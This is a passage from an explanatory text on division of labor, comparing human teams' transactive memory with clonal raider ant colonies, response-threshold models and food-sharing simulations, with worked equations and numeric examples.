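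Each hospital has its own equipment and procedures as well as its own staff, so we can't tell from the surgeons' results how much of the benefit came from knowing particular colleagues. The results also don't show that general skill is unimportant, because these surgeons were already highly trained and a few more operations may have added little to what they could do anywhere. The radio experiments are better evidence about partners, because students in each condition learned the same task and only the people changed.

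In a 2019 meta-analysis, Bachrach, Lewis and colleagues also found that teams with stronger transactive memory tend to perform better. The correlation could arise partly because success makes people trust one another's knowledge.

Shared knowledge can also hinder a group when only some members leave. Lewis, Belliveau and colleagues found in 2007 that the remaining members tended to keep their old division of knowledge, even when it didn't suit the newcomers. Roberts and Goldstone suggest changing group members after several games to see how long people take to adjust. Their groups stayed together for all ten games, so we don't know whether someone who held still in one group would do so in another.

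### Colonies and shared rewards

In most social insects, one or a few queens reproduce, and sterile or nearly sterile workers do everything else. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Division of labour in colony defence in a clonal ant*, note that biologists often think of such a colony as a "superorganism", with workers and queens specialized like the cells of a body. A sterile worker can pass on its genes only by helping relatives reproduce. Natural selection therefore favors behavior that helps the colony, much as a shared reward favors actions that help the team.

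Ant colonies are only partly like teams trained on a shared reward, because an individual ant doesn't learn from the colony's success. Selection changes ants' behavior over generations, which is closer to evolving robot controllers by their team's score than to learning from a reward. Workers in most colonies also differ genetically, which can create conflicts over who reproduces.

The clonal raider ant has no queens, and every ant is a worker that lays its own eggs, according to Princeton University's *Ant-y social* (2018). But the ants in a colony are genetically almost identical, so a nestmate's offspring carry nearly the same genes as an ant's own. The species is therefore useful for studying how very similar individuals come to do different work.

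### Response thresholds

The most common explanation of division of labor in insects is that workers need different amounts of prompting before they start a task. Each task has a stimulus, such as hunger in the colony, that grows stronger while nobody does the task. In the version used in Ulrich, Kawakatsu and colleagues (2021), in *Response thresholds alone cannot explain empirical patterns of division of labor*, an idle ant $i$ that encounters the stimulus for task $j$ starts the task with probability

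$$P_{ij}=\frac{s_j^{\eta}}{s_j^{\eta}+\theta_{ij}^{\eta}}.$$

Here $s_j$ is the strength of the stimulus, $\theta_{ij}$ is the ant's threshold for the task, and $\eta$ determines how sharply the ant responds. When the stimulus equals the threshold, the probability is one half.

Suppose one ant has a threshold of 10 for foraging, another has a threshold of 20, and $\eta=2$. When the stimulus (hunger) is 10, the first ant starts foraging with probability $100/(100+100)=0.5$ and the second with probability $100/(100+400)=0.2$. If the first ant brings back food, hunger falls and the second becomes even less likely to go. If the first ant disappears, hunger rises, and when it reaches 20 the second ant forages with probability 0.5, without needing to know that its nestmate is gone.

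The work also affects the stimulus. If all ants are equally efficient, the model updates it at every step by

$$s_{t+1}=s_t+\delta-\alpha\,\frac{n_t}{n},$$

where $\delta$ is how fast the need grows, $\alpha$ is how efficiently an ant reduces it, and $n_t$ of the $n$ ants are doing the task. With $\delta=0.6$ and $\alpha=2$, the stimulus stays level when 30 percent of the ants are working. In a colony of ten, that means three foragers. Ants with low thresholds will usually be the ones that forage.

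The model explains how small differences between ants can lead to specialization, but not where the differences come from. In this simple version, each ant's thresholds are random at the start and stay fixed. The model therefore assumes the kind of initial difference that two identical learners have to develop by chance.

### Nearly identical ants

Ulrich, Saragosti and colleagues (2018), in *Fitness benefits and emergent division of labour*, tested how little ants can differ and still divide labor. They formed colonies of 1 to 16 clonal raider ants with the same genes and age, marked each ant with paint and tracked it with cameras. A division of labor appeared in colonies of as few as six. In larger colonies, each ant behaved more consistently and the ants differed more from one another.

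Larger colonies also raised more offspring per ant and kept conditions in the nest more stable. In the researchers' model, most of the added stability came from group size itself, although they had expected to credit division of labor. A larger colony is more likely to have an ant free when the larvae need care, even if every ant does every job. Division of labor contributed, but Princeton University reports that the colonies could have benefited without it.

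The researchers had also expected to need social interactions to explain the specialization. According to *The emergence of division of labor among clonal ants*, an account by members of the team, they set out to build a model with such interactions and used the ordinary threshold model only for comparison. The ordinary model reproduced the results. This doesn't prove that the ants ignore one another, but the observed pattern gives no reason to think they need to recognize individual nestmates.

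The threshold model's predictions matched the results less closely in the 2021 study, which compared 120 colonies. Some colonies contained ants of one type, and others contained an equal mix of two genotypes, two ages or two body sizes. The researchers measured how far each ant ranged across its dish, because ants that forage spend more time away from the nest. If the types differed only in their thresholds, mixing them should make their behavior diverge, with the more responsive type doing more of the work. Ants of different body sizes did diverge when mixed. Mixing ages had no clear effect, and ants of different genotypes behaved more alike in mixed colonies than in separate ones.

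Ulrich and colleagues reproduced all three results by also letting ants differ in efficiency and larvae differ in how much work they demand. In the earlier example with $\delta=0.6$, a colony of ants with an efficiency of 2 needs 30 percent of them at work, while one with an efficiency of 4.5 needs only 13 percent. In an equal mixture, if both types respond alike, about 18 percent of each will be working, since $0.6/3.25\approx0.18$. The efficient ants therefore work more than they would in a colony of only their own type, and the others work less. Both types change because they respond to the same stimulus, though it may look as if they are copying one another.

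Even ants of the same genotype and age can differ consistently in how they respond to danger. Li and colleagues put a dead ant of another species into colonies of four or eight clonal raider ants three times, an hour apart. Some ants attacked the intruder at most encounters, while others never did. An ant's rank within its colony in one trial partly predicted its rank in the next. The pattern was stronger in colonies of eight, where the correlation between the second and third trials was 0.46, compared with 0.41 in colonies of four.

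Because Li and colleagues adjusted for how often each ant met the intruder, they think the differences probably reflect response thresholds. Some ants kept their roles for a few hours, but the study doesn't show how long such roles last or why such similar ants have different thresholds.

### Specialization through shared food

*Resource sharing is sufficient for the emergence of division of labour* (Kreider, Janzen and colleagues, 2022) describes how individuals can specialize even if they all have the same threshold. In the simulation, 100 individuals start with a nutrition level of 50 and lose one unit at every time step. Those that sense their level is below 50 go foraging, while the others do jobs in the nest, which the researchers call nursing. Individuals judge their own level slightly inaccurately, so by chance some go out before others.

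A foraging trip lasts 5 steps and brings back 10 units of food. An individual that leaves with just under 50 units and keeps all the food loses 5 units and gains 10, so it returns with almost 55. It then nurses for about 5 steps, until its level falls below 50 again. Without sharing, everyone alternates between foraging and nursing.

If the forager gives half the food to a nurse, the 5 units it keeps only replace the 5 it lost on the trip, so it is as hungry as when it left and will probably go out again. The nurse gains 5 units and uses them up over the next 5 steps, so it tends to stay just above the threshold and keep nursing. Sharing therefore causes a chance difference in who went out first to become a lasting difference in who does which work.

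To measure specialization, Kreider and colleagues counted how often individuals chose the same task as last time. If $\bar q$ is that proportion, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the overall shares of the two tasks, the score is

$$D=\frac{\bar q}{p_1^2+p_2^2}-1.$$

When both tasks are equally common, $D$ is −1 if individuals always switch, 0 if they choose at random and 1 if they never switch. $D$ was −1 without sharing and about 0.6 with equal sharing, which means individuals repeated their last task about 80 percent of the time under equal sharing.

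The score reached 1 when better-fed individuals got more of the food. In one version, an individual at 60 that shares 10 units with another at 40 gets about 5.5 of them. This small advantage widens the gap, so the better-fed one is even less likely to forage next time. Specialization also increased when foraging used more energy than nursing.

Unlike accelerating returns, this mechanism doesn't require specialists to be more productive. The simulation includes no benefit from specializing and no evolution, so the roles appear whether or not they help the group. Kreider and colleagues suggest that evolution might later build on such a division. Their results show that food sharing can produce roles, but not that it did so in any of the ant experiments.

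### Nestmates and partners

In both insect models, individuals respond to hunger and other needs without using knowledge of particular nestmates, so a colony can replace a worker with any other that responds in the same way. The unicorn game suggests that people can divide work with similarly little information, but they also learn who is good at what. Students who trained together to build radios benefited from this knowledge, but lost the benefit when they had to work with others.

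Ulrich and colleagues caution that their model only suggests possible mechanisms, and that experience and social interactions may also change how ants respond. Kreider and colleagues propose a test that would help distinguish between the explanations. Researchers would make sure that all the ants were equally well fed, then move them to new groups. If lasting thresholds determine an ant's job, an ant that foraged in its old group should tend to forage in the new one. If differences in nutrition determined its job, its old job should not predict its new one.
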